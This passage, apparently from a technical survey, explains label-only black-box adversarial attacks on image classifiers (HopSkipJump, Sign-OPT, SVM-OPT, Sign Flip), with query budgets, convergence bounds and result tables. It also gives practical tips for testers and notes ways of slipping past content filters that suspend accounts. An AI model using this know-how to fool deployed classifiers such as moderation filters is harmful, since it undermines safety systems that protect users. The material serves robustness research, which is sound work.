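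They also compared step lengths on the same network, in every case halving the step until it succeeded. Their choice of r/√t did best. A step of r/t, or of r with no decay, was slightly slower, and fixed steps of 0.01, 0.1 and 1.0 did worse. Searching a grid of step lengths used more queries at first but eventually converged at a similar rate.

The starting batch size of 100 is not derived from theory. Growing the batch with √t makes the estimates more accurate as the attack proceeds, but the exact batch size may not matter much. Maho and colleagues report that it does not affect the speed of convergence, because smaller batches give smaller but more frequent improvements. The flat boundary suggests why. With the best step length, the squared sideways offset from the nearest boundary point shrinks by a fraction of roughly c²·tan²α, where c is the cosine of the estimate and α is the angle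 between z − x and the normal. This approximation holds while the fraction is small. Since c² is proportional to the batch size B, doubling B doubles both this fraction and the number of queries used for the estimate. Very small batches would still be wasteful, because every iteration also uses queries for a binary search.

### What 20,000 queries buy

An ℓ2 attack on a 224×224 colour photograph uses 26 queries per iteration for binary search. The batches of queries for the normal estimates total 100·(√1 + √2 + … + √T) over T iterations, or about 100·(2/3)·T^1.5. For T = 42, the approximation gives 18,100 queries and the exact sum is about 18,450.

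The 42 binary searches add 1,092 queries, the final search adds 26, and each iteration needs at least one query to test its step. The total is about 19,600, which leaves about 400 of a 20,000-query budget for finding a starting image and halving steps. A 43rd iteration would need almost 700 more, so the budget allows about 42 iterations. About 94% of the queries go to estimating normals, and those in the same batch can run in parallel because they don't depend on one another.

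The table gives the same calculation for smaller budgets, with the expected cosine of the last estimate from Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' formula.

| Query budget | Iterations (about) | Probes in the last batch | Expected cosine, 32×32 colour | Expected cosine, 224×224 colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5 | 224 | 0.21 | 0.03 |
| 5,000 | 16 | 400 | 0.28 | 0.04 |
| 20,000 | 42 | 648 | 0.34 | 0.05 |

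On the larger image, even the last estimate is about 87 degrees from the true normal.

Software defaults do not match any of these budgets. Foolbox runs 64 iterations, or about 36,000 queries on a 224×224 photograph. The default in heart-library's *Source code for heart_library.attacks.evasion.hop_skip_jump* is 50 iterations, or about 25,000 queries if its batches grow in the same way. Both also have a "maximum number of evaluations" of 10,000, which limits the batch in a single iteration, not the total number of queries. With the default growth, a batch would reach that limit only at iteration 10,000. The documentation copied on ecosyste.ms warns about the equivalent setting in the original code and advises anyone comparing attacks to add their own query counter.

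### Results against the boundary attack and OPT

Chen and colleagues compared HopSkipJump with the boundary attack and with OPT, a 2018 attack by Cheng and colleagues that measures the distance to the boundary along different directions. They used 1,000 correctly classified images each from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and 100 from ImageNet, spread over ten classes. All three attacks started with the same procedure, and in targeted tests they used the same target label and starting image. For the boundary attack and OPT, Chen and colleagues used public code with its suggested settings.

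The table shows some of the median distortions, with pixel values between 0 and 1. The MNIST model is a small convolutional network, and the others are ResNets with 20 layers for the CIFAR sets and 50 for ImageNet. Each cell gives the medians for HopSkipJump, the boundary attack and OPT, in that order.

| Norm, data set and goal | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
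| ℓ2, MNIST, untargeted | 2.46 / 6.14 / 6.79 | 1.67 / 5.45 / 3.76 | 1.48 / 1.50 / 2.07 |
| ℓ2, CIFAR-10, untargeted | 0.56 / 2.78 / 2.07 | 0.21 / 2.34 / 0.77 | 0.13 / 0.27 / 0.29 |
| ℓ2, CIFAR-10, targeted | 2.53 / 7.83 / 8.21 | 0.41 / 5.91 / 4.76 | 0.21 / 0.59 / 1.06 |
| ℓ2, CIFAR-100, targeted | 6.12 / 9.30 / 12.43 | 0.92 / 7.40 / 8.34 | 0.29 / 1.61 / 4.06 |
| ℓ2, ImageNet, untargeted | 9.75 / 36.86 / 33.60 | 2.30 / 31.95 / 13.91 | 0.84 / 2.71 / 5.26 |
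| ℓ2, ImageNet, targeted | 71.99 / 87.49 / 84.38 | 38.79 / 82.91 / 71.83 | 10.95 / 40.92 / 53.78 |
| ℓ∞, CIFAR-10, untargeted | 0.023 / 0.127 / 0.128 | 0.008 / 0.105 / 0.096 | 0.005 / 0.019 / 0.073 |
| ℓ∞, ImageNet, untargeted | 0.057 / 0.262 / 0.287 | 0.017 / 0.234 / 0.271 | 0.007 / 0.030 / 0.248 |

HopSkipJump has the lowest median distance in all 72 comparisons that Chen and colleagues report, including those not shown here. In the ℓ2 rows for CIFAR and ImageNet, it reaches a smaller median distance with 5,000 queries than the boundary attack does with 20,000. On MNIST, the boundary attack nearly matches it by 20,000 queries (1.50 against 1.48), so HopSkipJump's advantage there is only in speed.

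HopSkipJump's advantage over the boundary attack is larger in ℓ∞. On CIFAR-10, about 70% of its untargeted examples were within 8 brightness steps of the original in every entry after 1,000 queries. The boundary attack needed 20,000 queries to reach that rate. But the boundary attack is built to minimise ℓ2 distance, so this comparison mostly shows the value of having an ℓ∞ version.

The boundary attack's default settings also seem to have worsened its results at the smaller budgets. Its median distortion on ImageNet was still 31.95 after 5,000 queries, whereas Guo and colleagues, running their own version of the attack on a ResNet-50, needed a median of 4,020 queries to reach 12.27. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because theirs covers only successful runs and uses different images. But the gap is so large that some of HopSkipJump's advantage at 1,000 and 5,000 queries probably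 comes from a badly tuned baseline. Its advantage at 20,000 queries is better evidence, because by then the boundary attack has had time to adjust its steps.

Chen and colleagues also compare their results with white-box attacks. On CIFAR-10, the targeted Carlini-Wagner attack reached an average ℓ2 distortion of 0.33, and targeted HopSkipJump came close to that with 5,000 to 10,000 queries. On ImageNet, they compare the white-box attack's targeted result, 0.96, with HopSkipJump's untargeted result, although untargeted attacks are easier. Targeted HopSkipJump had a median distortion of 10.95 after 20,000 queries, more than ten times the white-box figure.

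### Where the attack runs into trouble

The main weakness that Chen and colleagues acknowledge is in targeted attacks on large photographs, where finding an imperceptible change still takes tens of thousands of queries. They explain that reaching one particular label is harder than reaching any wrong label, and that a starting picture chosen at random from the target class can lead the attack into a poor local minimum. They leave better starting points to future work and suggest combining the attack with a surrogate model.

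Wrong labels from the model harm the attack more. In Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' tests on MNIST, changing 5% of the labels at random raised HopSkipJump's median perturbation from 0.006 to 0.022, on their own scale. Repeating every query three times and taking the majority label lowered it to 0.007, but used about three times as many queries. With 10% of labels changed, the median with majority voting was 0.013.

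The binary search causes most of the trouble. A search on an MNIST image takes 15 queries, and at a 5% error rate the chance that all 15 answers are right is 46%. One wrong answer can leave z far from the boundary, where all the probes return the same label. Errors affect the estimate of the normal much less, because a few wrong signs in a large batch weaken the average only slightly. PopSkipJump therefore replaces the binary search with one that estimates the error rate as it runs, and then sets the batch size accordingly. Its median stayed at 0.006 at both noise levels.

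Rounding causes a similar failure on services that accept only ordinary image files. At an ℓ2 distance of 10 on a 224×224 photograph, the default δ changes a typical entry by about 0.0000002, while one brightness step in an 8-bit file is about 23,000 times larger. Nearly all the probes in a batch would round to the same image and return the same label. An attacker could use much longer probes, but then the bias from curvature may no longer be negligible.

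The finished example is also fragile because it lies almost exactly on the boundary. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (2026) tested a version of HopSkipJump that alters a compressed representation of the image. ResNet-50 accuracy on the resulting images was 37.9% after 360 queries but rose to 45.2% with a larger budget. The extra queries had moved the images closer to the originals, and many returned to their original class when saved as 8-bit files. A tester who needs a working file can push the result slightly past the boundary, round it, and query it once more.

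The attack is also easier to obstruct because its queries are so close to the boundary. Chen and colleagues suggest that a service could restrict queries near the boundary or return "unknown" for low-confidence inputs.

Another difficulty is that about half of all probes get the original label, which some services penalise. In *Rewriting the Budget*, Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025) give the example of a social network that filters sexual images and suspends accounts after about ten violations. If half of an attacker's posts trigger the filter, the account lasts for about 20 posts. They keep HopSkipJump's estimator, which they consider more efficient than OPT's when all queries count equally, but move the centre of the probes away from the original image so that fewer trigger the filter. They then give the probes that do trigger it more weight in the average.

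## Sign-OPT: one query per direction instead of a binary search

Sign-OPT searches for the direction in which the decision boundary lies closest to the original image. It uses one query to test whether the boundary is closer in a slightly different direction. Its predecessor, OPT, had the same goal but ran a binary search for every direction it tried.

### Distance as a function of direction

In OPT, Cheng and colleagues split a perturbation into a direction, θ, and a length, and define g(θ) as the distance from the original image, x, to the boundary along θ:

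g(θ) = the smallest λ > 0 for which x + λθ/‖θ‖ has a wrong label,

where ‖θ‖ is the ℓ2 length of θ. In a targeted attack, the label has to be the target label. If a ray never reaches such an image, g is infinite. The attack searches for the θ with the smallest g(θ), and the adversarial example is the point where that ray meets the boundary.

For example, suppose x is a two-pixel image at the origin and the label changes wherever the first coordinate exceeds 3. A ray from x meets the boundary at distance 5 in direction (0.6, 0.8), 3.75 in direction (0.8, 0.6), and 3 in direction (1, 0). The distance shrinks steadily as the ray turns toward (1, 0), so it has a slope that the attack can follow, unlike the label, which takes only two values.

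This function is usually smooth, but not always. *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2025) proves that g has a gradient at θ if the model's score margin varies smoothly and is still changing along the ray where the ray meets the boundary. The second condition generally fails when the ray only grazes a bulge in the boundary. A tiny turn can then make the ray miss the bulge, so g jumps to the distance of the next crossing. In a targeted attack, the ray may miss the target region altogether.

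Smooth scores help but aren't essential. Cheng and colleagues plotted g for a gradient-boosted tree model, which combines many decision trees, and found that g was continuous even though the model's boundary is made of straight steps. On MNIST, OPT reduced the average ℓ2 distortion for a tree model with 98% accuracy to 0.55 in about 32,000 queries. The tree model was much easier to fool than a convolutional network, for which the average was still 1.01 after 126,000 queries.

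### Why OPT needs so many queries

To measure g for the first time, OPT moves along the ray in equal steps until the label changes, then runs a binary search within the last step. Later measurements take fewer queries because the boundary should be at close to the previous distance. OPT lengthens or shortens that distance by 1% at a time until it has a point on each side of the boundary, then halves the interval until it is short enough.

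OPT estimates the slope of g from finite differences with a step of β = 0.005. It averages over 20 random directions u, and each direction needs its own search. The searches must also be precise, because dividing by β magnifies any error. If one distance is 0.001 too large and the other 0.001 too small, the slope is wrong by 0.4.

(Cheng and colleagues draw u from a Gaussian distribution and don't mention rescaling it. On a 224×224 colour photograph, a standard Gaussian vector is about 388 units long. With β = 0.005 and θ of length 1, it would turn the ray by about 63 degrees, so anyone implementing OPT from the paper should scale u to length 1 first.)

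OPT came with a convergence guarantee, which the boundary attack lacks. If the gradient of g changes at a limited rate and the errors in g are small enough, it takes on the order of d/δ² iterations to bring the average squared length of the gradient down to δ², where d is the number of entries in the image. The theorem bounds the number of iterations, not queries, and g must be computed more accurately as δ shrinks.

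In untargeted tests on 100 images per data set, OPT generally reached smaller distortions than the boundary attack with fewer queries. On MNIST, its average distortion was 1.05 after about 52,000 queries, against 1.11 after 143,000 for the boundary attack. On ImageNet, it reached 3.11 after 237,000 queries, against 3.77 after 261,000. The boundary attack did slightly better in the targeted tests on CIFAR-10, reaching 0.221 at about 141,000 queries, against 0.237 for OPT.

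### Testing a turn with one label

The 2019 *Sign-OPT* paper replaces the finite difference with its sign. Let r = g(θ) be the current distance to the boundary. The attack draws a random direction u, turns the ray slightly towards it, and queries the point at the same distance along the new ray:

x + r(θ + εu)/‖θ + εu‖,

where ε is a small number. If the label there is wrong, the boundary along the new ray is closer than r, and the sign of g(θ + εu) − g(θ) is −1. If the model still gives the original label, the boundary is further away, and the sign is +1.

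In the two-pixel example, let θ = (0.6, 0.8), so that r = 5. A turn to (0.7, 0.8) puts the query at (3.29, 3.76), where the label is wrong, so the turn shortens the distance to the boundary. A turn to (0.5, 0.8) puts it at (2.65, 4.24), where the label is still right, so the turn lengthens the distance. OPT would have measured the new distances, 4.56 and 5.66, while Sign-OPT determines only that the first is shorter than 5 and the second is longer.

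The query can give the wrong sign if the new ray passes through a thin wrong-label region and leaves it before reaching distance r, because the query then returns the original label even though g has fallen. OPT's local search would usually miss the thin region too, because it also starts from the previous distance.

If each binary search takes 15 queries, measuring the slope in 200 directions would take 3,000 queries, while Sign-OPT would get all 200 signs with 200. In practice, OPT used only 20 directions per step, but even those would need about 300 queries.

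Using signs alone reduces the accuracy of the estimate only when the number of directions is held fixed, and even then the loss is modest, though Ma and colleagues call it significant. With q mutually perpendicular directions and exact slopes, the squared cosine between the estimate and the true gradient averages q/d, where d is the number of input dimensions. With signs alone, Xu and colleagues' formula gives about 64% of that when q is large. For 200 directions on a 32×32 colour image, the typical cosine falls from 0.26 to 0.20.

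For the same number of queries, signs give a far better estimate than exact slopes. If an exact slope takes 15 queries, 200 queries yield about 13 slopes, and the typical cosine is only 0.07. The squared cosine is nearly ten times higher with signs, and Ma and colleagues say it determines the speed of convergence under certain assumptions. That difference roughly matches the fivefold to tenfold saving in queries that the *Sign-OPT* paper claims over earlier attacks.

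### The full attack

An untargeted attack runs as follows:

1. Measure g along 100 random directions and start from the one with the smallest value.
2. Draw Q = 200 random directions u and query the model once for each, as above.
3. Multiply each u by its sign and average the results. This gives an estimate, ĝ, of the gradient of g.
4. Choose a step length η by line search, which tries different lengths and compares the resulting distances, and replace θ with θ − ηĝ.
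5. Measure g along the new θ with OPT's local search, and return to step 2.

Directions that shortened the distance have sign −1, and step 4 subtracts the estimate, so the ray turns towards them and away from the others. For a targeted attack, step 1 uses the directions from x to 100 training images of the target class.

With 15 queries for the measurement in step 5, each iteration uses at least 215 queries, plus those for the line search. A budget of 4,000 queries therefore allows at most 18 iterations, and 30,000 allows about 139. Running a 15-query search along all 100 starting directions would use 1,500 queries before the first step.

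The single-query test can complete the start with far fewer queries. After measuring the first direction, a tester can query each new direction at the shortest distance found so far and run a full search only if the label is wrong there. In a random order, a new shortest distance turns up about five times in 100 directions, so the start would take about 180 queries.

The number of directions, 200, was tuned on a small set of examples. Using fewer made the estimates noisier and slowed convergence, while using many more made each step take too long. The final distortion was about the same in every case. In later tests, Ma and colleagues also used 200 directions and stopped each binary search at a precision of 0.0001.

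To isolate the benefit of the single-query test, the *Sign-OPT* paper also adds it to ZO-SignSGD, which estimates a gradient and keeps only the sign of each entry, so every entry of θ moves by the same amount. Replacing the binary searches in ZO-SignSGD's gradient estimate with the single-query test greatly reduced its query count. Sign-OPT still did better, probably because it keeps the size of each entry in its averaged gradient estimate.

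### What the convergence bound guarantees

The *Sign-OPT* paper gives a bound on the expected length of the gradient of g after T iterations with Q directions each:

E‖∇g(θ)‖ = O(√d/√T + d/√Q).

The O means that the bound holds up to a constant factor. A gradient near zero means only that small turns no longer help. The bound assumes that the gradient of g changes at a rate of at most L, that its length never exceeds some σ, and that the noise in the estimate is symmetric with a single peak. The step length has to be proportional to 1/(Q√(dT)), and ε to 1/(dT). (The last line of the proof has d/T as the first term, but these step lengths lead to √d/√T, as in the theorem.)

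The first term goes to zero as the attack runs longer, but the second depends only on Q, the number of directions per iteration. In the proof, the second term is larger than σd/√Q. Since the gradient's length is at most σ by assumption, the bound adds nothing until Q exceeds d². For a 32×32 colour image, that is more than 9 million directions per iteration. The attack uses 200, so the theorem guarantees very little about it in practice.

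Xu and colleagues later derived a rate of O((ln T)/T) for the gap between g(θ) and its minimum, assuming that g is smooth and convex. This assumption can't hold exactly, because lengthening θ doesn't change g(θ), and a convex function with that property has to be constant. The result is therefore better read as describing an idealised problem than as a guarantee for a real network.

### The SVM-OPT variant

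SVM-OPT uses the same 200 labels but combines them differently. It borrows the support vector machine, a method that separates two groups of points with the widest possible gap. Each direction u is a point, and its sign y is the group it belongs to. SVM-OPT finds the shortest vector z for which

y·(z·u) ≥ 1 for every probe,

so that z agrees with every observed sign, and uses z in place of ĝ. (The paper gives the condition as z·u ≥ y, which would let z disagree with every probe whose sign is −1.)

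The two versions performed almost identically in the *Sign-OPT* paper's tests because 200 random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are very nearly perpendicular. If the directions are mutually perpendicular and have length 1, the shortest z is exactly the sum of the signed directions, which is Sign-OPT's estimate before scaling. The extra computation could help only if the number of directions were close to the number of entries in the image.

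Ma and colleagues found SVM-OPT somewhat worse than Sign-OPT on a Vision Transformer (ViT), a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. SVM-OPT's mean distortion was 5.07, against 4.57 for Sign-OPT, after 10,000 queries in untargeted attacks, and 10.32 against 8.27 after 20,000 queries in targeted attacks. The geometry doesn't explain a gap this large, so the solver or the implementation may be responsible. Either way, there seems to be little reason to use SVM-OPT.

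### Results against earlier attacks

The *Sign-OPT* paper compares its attack with OPT, the boundary attack, and the biased boundary attack of Brunner and colleagues, run without its surrogate model. The untargeted tests used 100 correctly classified images from each data set. The table gives the average ℓ2 distortion, with the success rate in brackets. The distortion thresholds for success were 1.5 on MNIST, 0.5 on CIFAR-10 and 3.0 on ImageNet, where the model was a ResNet-50.

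| Data set and queries | Boundary attack | OPT | Biased boundary attack | Sign-OPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 4,000 | 4.24 (1%) | 3.65 (3%) | 1.74 (41%) | 1.54 (46%) |
| MNIST, 14,000 | 2.13 (16.3%) | 1.76 (36%) | 1.68 (43%) | 1.09 (94%) |
| CIFAR-10, 4,000 | 3.12 (2.3%) | 0.77 (37%) | 0.29 (75%) | 0.26 (73%) |
| CIFAR-10, 12,000 | 0.78 (29.2%) | 0.33 (61%) | 0.24 (80%) | 0.13 (95%) |
| ImageNet, 4,000 | 209.63 (0%) | 83.85 (2%) | 16.69 (12%) | 23.19 (8%) |
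| ImageNet, 30,000 | 17.40 (16.6%) | 16.77 (14%) | 13.27 (12%) | 2.99 (50%) |
| ImageNet, 160,000 | 4.62 (41.6%) | 4.27 (34%) | 12.88 (12%) | 1.21 (90%) |

The comparison with OPT is the most informative because the two attacks minimise the same function. On ImageNet, Sign-OPT reached 2.99 with 30,000 queries, while OPT was still at 4.27 after 160,000, more than five times as many. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, Sign-OPT did better with 4,000 queries than OPT did with 14,000 and 12,000 respectively.

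With only 4,000 queries on ImageNet, however, the biased boundary attack did better, averaging 16.69 against Sign-OPT's 23.19. It also had a slightly higher success rate on CIFAR-10, but a difference of two images in 100 means little. The biased attack's low-frequency noise gives it better directions from the start, whereas Sign-OPT can take at most 18 steps, each based on a very rough estimate.

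The biased attack then almost stopped improving. Its success rate on ImageNet was 12% at 4,000 queries and still 12% at 160,000. The cause is probably its step-size schedule, which was wasteful in long runs, rather than a limit of biased noise in general.

The boundary attack's average of 209.63 at 4,000 queries also looks odd, because its median on ImageNet was 36.86 after only 1,000 queries in Chen and colleagues' HopSkipJump tests. A gap this large suggests a poor starting image or poor settings, even though averages and medians can differ a lot. Its results at 160,000 queries are a fairer comparison, and Sign-OPT is still well ahead of them.

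The paper also says that Sign-OPT did better than the white-box Carlini-Wagner attack on CIFAR-10, with 0.13 against 0.25. The white-box attack was probably badly tuned. Cheng and colleagues had earlier reported 0.10 for Carlini-Wagner on the same kind of network, also with 82.5% accuracy, after tuning the attack's main constant for each image. The claim is better supported on ImageNet, where Sign-OPT reached 1.21 after 160,000 queries, below both the 1.51 that the paper reports for Carlini-Wagner and the 1.94 in the earlier tests.

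In targeted tests on MNIST, Sign-OPT needed about 12,000 queries to match Carlini-Wagner's average distortion of 1.51. The other label-only attacks in that comparison needed more than 120,000.

### How the estimate differs from HopSkipJump's

The claimed five- to tenfold reduction in queries doesn't apply to HopSkipJump, which appeared a few months before Sign-OPT. The *Sign-OPT* paper covers HopSkipJump only in an appendix. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the two attacks used a similar number of queries, and Sign-OPT sometimes ended with a smaller distortion. According to the paper, HopSkipJump was slightly faster at first and Sign-OPT caught up later.

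HopSkipJump and Sign-OPT both multiply each random direction by a sign and add up the results, but they place their probes differently. HopSkipJump places them in every direction around a boundary point, so some are slightly closer to the original image than others. Sign-OPT rotates the ray about the original image, which keeps every probe at the same distance r from it.

The *Sign-OPT* paper attributes the difference in results to the type of estimate, describing HopSkipJump's as "one-point" and its own as "two-point". In ordinary zeroth-order estimation, a one-point estimate multiplies u by g(θ + εu) alone, while a two-point estimate first subtracts g(θ). Without the subtraction, g(θ), which can be large, obscures the small change in g that shows the slope along u. One-point estimates therefore vary much more from batch to batch.

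That explanation doesn't fit these two attacks, because both use only labels and give every direction a weight of +1 or −1, so there is no large value to subtract. Both also start from a boundary point, where the score margin is already zero. For 200 probes on a 32×32 colour image, the formulas for both estimates give a cosine of about 0.20. The paper also calls HopSkipJump's estimate unbiased, but Chen and colleagues' own theorem allows for bias.

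A better explanation is that HopSkipJump estimates the whole normal to the boundary, including the part that points along the ray from x, which doesn't help to turn the ray. Near the end of an attack, when the ray is almost perpendicular to the boundary, nearly all of the normal lies along the ray, and the useful sideways part is small compared with the noise. Sign-OPT's probes all lie at the same distance from x, so their labels depend only on the sideways part.

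For a flat boundary, let α be the angle between the ray and the normal, and let c be the cosine of the angle between each attack's estimate and the direction it is estimating. With the best possible step, one iteration of Sign-OPT increases cos²α by c²·sin²α. One iteration of HopSkipJump increases it by about c²·sin⁴α when c is small. HopSkipJump's progress per iteration is therefore about sin²α times Sign-OPT's, or 99% of it at 85 degrees, 50% at 45 degrees and 3% at 10 degrees.

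This would explain why Sign-OPT overtakes HopSkipJump late in a run, but not why HopSkipJump leads early. HopSkipJump may lead early because it uses fewer queries to start and its first batches are smaller. Real boundaries also curve, and neither attack always finds the best step.

Xu and colleagues and Ma and colleagues compared HopSkipJump and Sign-OPT on larger ImageNet models, using 1,000 images. The papers come from the same group and report identical scores for Inception-v4, so they count as one independent comparison. Ma and colleagues used perpendicular probe directions for Sign-OPT, which makes almost no difference at this image size. The table gives mean ℓ2 distortions, with HopSkipJump first and Sign-OPT second. The Swin Transformer, like ViT, processes an image in patches.

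| Model and goal | 2,000 queries | 10,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v4, untargeted | 44.53 / 48.23 | 11.65 / 8.79 | Not reported |
| ViT, untargeted | 19.39 / 25.29 | 5.64 / 4.57 | Not reported |
| Swin Transformer, untargeted | 45.86 / 53.40 | 10.64 / 9.90 | Not reported |
| Inception-v4, targeted | 79.00 / 65.20 | 32.95 / 27.53 | 19.52 / 16.28 |
| ViT, targeted | 44.85 / 41.87 | 14.15 / 13.87 | 8.92 / 8.27 |
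| Swin Transformer, targeted | 50.96 / 44.91 | 21.73 / 25.27 | 12.75 / 19.95 |

As expected, HopSkipJump leads in untargeted attacks on all three models at 2,000 queries, and Sign-OPT leads on all three at 10,000. On Inception-v4 and the Swin Transformer, Sign-OPT is already ahead at 4,000. For untargeted attacks, a tester with 1,000 or 2,000 queries should therefore prefer HopSkipJump of the two, and one with 10,000 should prefer Sign-OPT, though the difference on the Swin Transformer is small.

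In targeted attacks, Sign-OPT leads throughout on Inception-v4 and ViT. On the Swin Transformer it starts ahead, but has fallen behind by the 6,000th query and ends with a distortion more than 50% larger than HopSkipJump's. One possible reason is that Sign-OPT's line search looks for steps that reduce the distance, so the attack can get stuck in a direction that no small turn improves. HopSkipJump can accept a step that temporarily increases the distance, which may help it escape such directions.

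All of these comparisons use the ℓ2 norm. According to *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, attacks that try to recover a gradient this way struggle particularly in ℓ∞.

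## Sign Flip: searching over the signs of the perturbation

Sign Flip is a label-only attack for the ℓ∞ norm that does not estimate a gradient or a normal. It repeatedly shrinks the perturbation and reverses the signs of a few randomly chosen entries, keeping each change only if the label is still wrong. Weilun Chen, Zhang and colleagues, in *Boosting Decision-based Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Random Sign Flip* (2020), designed it because existing label-only attacks used too many queries and did poorly in ℓ∞. (Weilun Chen is not the Chen who led the work on HopSkipJump.)

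### Corners of the box

An ℓ∞ limit of ε lets each entry of the input change independently by any amount from −ε to +ε, so the allowed perturbations form a box. At a corner of the box, every entry changes by exactly −ε or +ε, so the attack only has to choose the signs. If the model's scores change roughly linearly inside the box, the best perturbation is at a corner, because changing each entry by the full ε in the right direction helps the attack most.

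Weilun Chen and colleagues checked this on CIFAR-10 by drawing perturbations at random. Corners of the box fooled the model on 43.0% of images, compared with 18.2% for points drawn uniformly from the whole box. Part of the difference is due to size, since the uniform points typically have only 58% of a corner's ℓ2 length. But the extra length stays within the ℓ∞ limit, so an attacker loses nothing by using it.

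Drawing corners at random won't find one that closely follows the gradient. A theorem in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* gives a number of draws enough to find a corner whose cosine with the gradient is at least 0.1. For a 32×32 colour image and a 50% chance of success, with the theorem's constant set to 1, that number is about 1.5×10¹³ (printed in the paper as 1.5^13). The bound is loose. A direct calculation for a gradient spread over many entries gives about 50 million draws, which is still far too many, so an attack has to build on the signs it already has.

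The attack doesn't need to get every sign right. According to the same paper, getting the signs right for the 20–30% of entries with the largest gradients is enough to fool models on more than 70% of images from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

### One iteration

The attack starts from any image in another class, or in the target class for a targeted attack, and runs a binary search towards the original. Let r be the largest change to any entry in the resulting perturbation. Each iteration then uses two queries:

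1. Shrink. Add either +α or −α to every entry at random, then clip every entry to the range from −(r − α) to r − α. Query the model, and keep the new perturbation only if the label is still wrong.
2. Flip. Reverse the sign of each entry with a small probability p. Query the model, and again keep the result only if the label is still wrong.

The attack updates r and repeats until r is no larger than ε or the queries run out. It clips the pixels to their valid range before every query.

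Suppose a three-pixel image has the perturbation (0.100, −0.030, 0.098) and α = 0.004. Adding noise with signs +, + and − gives (0.104, −0.026, 0.094), and clipping at 0.096 gives (0.096, −0.026, 0.094). If the label is still wrong, r falls from 0.100 to 0.096. Flipping the first sign then gives (−0.096, −0.026, 0.094), which leaves r at 0.096.

The noise in the first step has a limited effect. An entry whose magnitude is at the current limit r is reduced to r − α whether the noise is positive or negative, and only entries with magnitude below α can change sign. The clipping has more effect. The starting perturbation is the difference between two images, so its entries vary widely in size. As the box shrinks, more of them are clipped to its limit and the perturbation approaches a corner of the box, so flipping signs becomes a search among corners.

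Weilun Chen and colleagues also examined the model's probabilities, which the attack does not use, during targeted attacks on DenseNet-121, a convolutional network, with 100 ImageNet photographs. Shrinking the perturbation always lowered the target label's probability and raised the original label's, even when the attack accepted the step. Some of the accepted sign flips raised the target label's probability and lowered the original label's, restoring part of the margin lost to shrinking. The attack accepted 49.3% of the shrinking steps and 24.2% of the flips.

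### Settings

Every ten iterations, the attack adjusts α and p according to how often the corresponding step has recently succeeded. The experiments used the same settings for every image:

| Setting | Starting value | If success exceeds 70% | If success is below 30% | Allowed range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α, amount of shrinking | 0.004 | Multiply by 1.5 | Divide by 1.5 | Between 0 and r |
| p, flip probability | 0.001 | Add 0.001 | Subtract 0.001 | 0.0001 to 0.01 |

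The starting α is about one brightness step. If it stayed there, reducing r from 0.1 to 0.031 would take 18 accepted shrinking steps.

Each entry has its own flip probability. After an accepted flip, the attack subtracts 0.0001 from the probability of every entry it reversed and adds 0.0001 to all the others. A sign that has just changed is therefore slightly less likely to change back.

On a 32×32 colour image, an attempt with p = 0.001 reverses about three of the 3,072 signs on average. Subtracting 0.001 from the starting value takes p to its minimum, where the average is 0.3 signs and nearly three-quarters of attempts reverse none. Those attempts leave the label wrong, so they count as successes and push p back up, but each one wastes a query. A tester can avoid this by redrawing whenever no sign is selected.

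For ImageNet, the attack draws both the noise and the flips at half the image's width and height, so a 224×224 image needs 112×112×3 = 37,632 random choices instead of 150,528. It enlarges the result to full size with bilinear interpolation, which blends neighbouring pixels to fill in new ones, and reverses every entry that an enlarged flip touches. One flip on the small grid can reverse a block of up to about 4×4 pixels in one colour channel. At the starting probability, about 38 entries on the small grid are flipped, which reverses up to 600 entries at full size.

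This fits Guo and colleagues' finding that a random walk makes faster progress with smoother noise. The attack also works at full resolution, but it needed more queries on most of the ImageNet models tested.

### Why flipping signs might work

Weilun Chen and colleagues explain the attack using a match rate, the share of entries on which two perturbations have the same sign minus the share on which they differ. It is 1 if all the signs agree, 0 if half do, and −1 if none do. They assume that many sign vectors fool the model, so one of them probably matches the current perturbation fairly well. Random flips can then raise the match rate further.

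To test whether there are many such vectors, they ran targeted projected gradient descent (PGD) from 100 random starting points for each of 1,000 ImageNet images. PGD is a white-box attack that repeatedly steps along the sign of the gradient and clips the result back into the box. For 87.8% of the images, every pair of the resulting perturbations had a match rate below 0.1, meaning that the two shared less than 55% of their signs. For untargeted attacks, the figure was 82.5%.

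This shows that the successful sign vectors are diverse, but it doesn't show that any of them is near the current perturbation. If they have little in common with one another, an arbitrary starting perturbation may have little in common with any of them. The match rate also counts every entry equally. Two perturbations could agree on the entries that most affect the model's output and differ on the rest, where PGD may have left the random starting signs unchanged.

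The second experiment gives better support. For each image, they compared random corners of the ε = 0.031 box with an adversarial perturbation that gave the wrong label a probability close to 1. Corners with a higher match tended to give the original label a lower probability and the wrong label a higher one. Raising the match should therefore make a perturbation more effective, at least on average.

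They also tracked the match during attacks on CIFAR-10 and found that it clearly rose. But they built the reference perturbation by running PGD from the attack's final result, and any sequence of changes that ended there would tend to grow more similar to the reference. The rise is therefore weak evidence that the flips were moving towards a vector that was already close at the start.

### How many signs to flip

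Suppose that a perturbation has d entries, w of which have the wrong sign compared with a good adversarial perturbation. Flipping k of them raises the match if more than half of the k had the wrong sign. The probability of this is

P(match rises) = Σ C(w, i)·C(d − w, k − i) / C(d, k), summed over every i from k/2 (not included) to k,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from n.

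If 4 of 10 entries have the wrong sign, flipping one at random helps with probability 0.4. Three flips help if at least two of them correct a wrong sign. There are 120 ways to choose three entries, of which 36 include exactly two wrong signs and 4 include three, so the probability is 40/120 = 1/3. Two flips help only if both correct a wrong sign, because correcting one and spoiling another leaves the number of correct signs unchanged. The probability of that is 6/45, or about 0.13.

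Flipping fewer signs is therefore more likely to help, but flipping several can correct more at once. The next table applies the formula to a 32×32 colour image when 40% of the perturbation's signs are wrong. The last column gives the average net number of signs corrected per attempt, optimistically assuming that the attack keeps a flip exactly when it raises the match.

| Signs flipped | Probability that the match rises | Average net correction per attempt |
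|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.48 |
| 9 | 0.27 | 0.52 |
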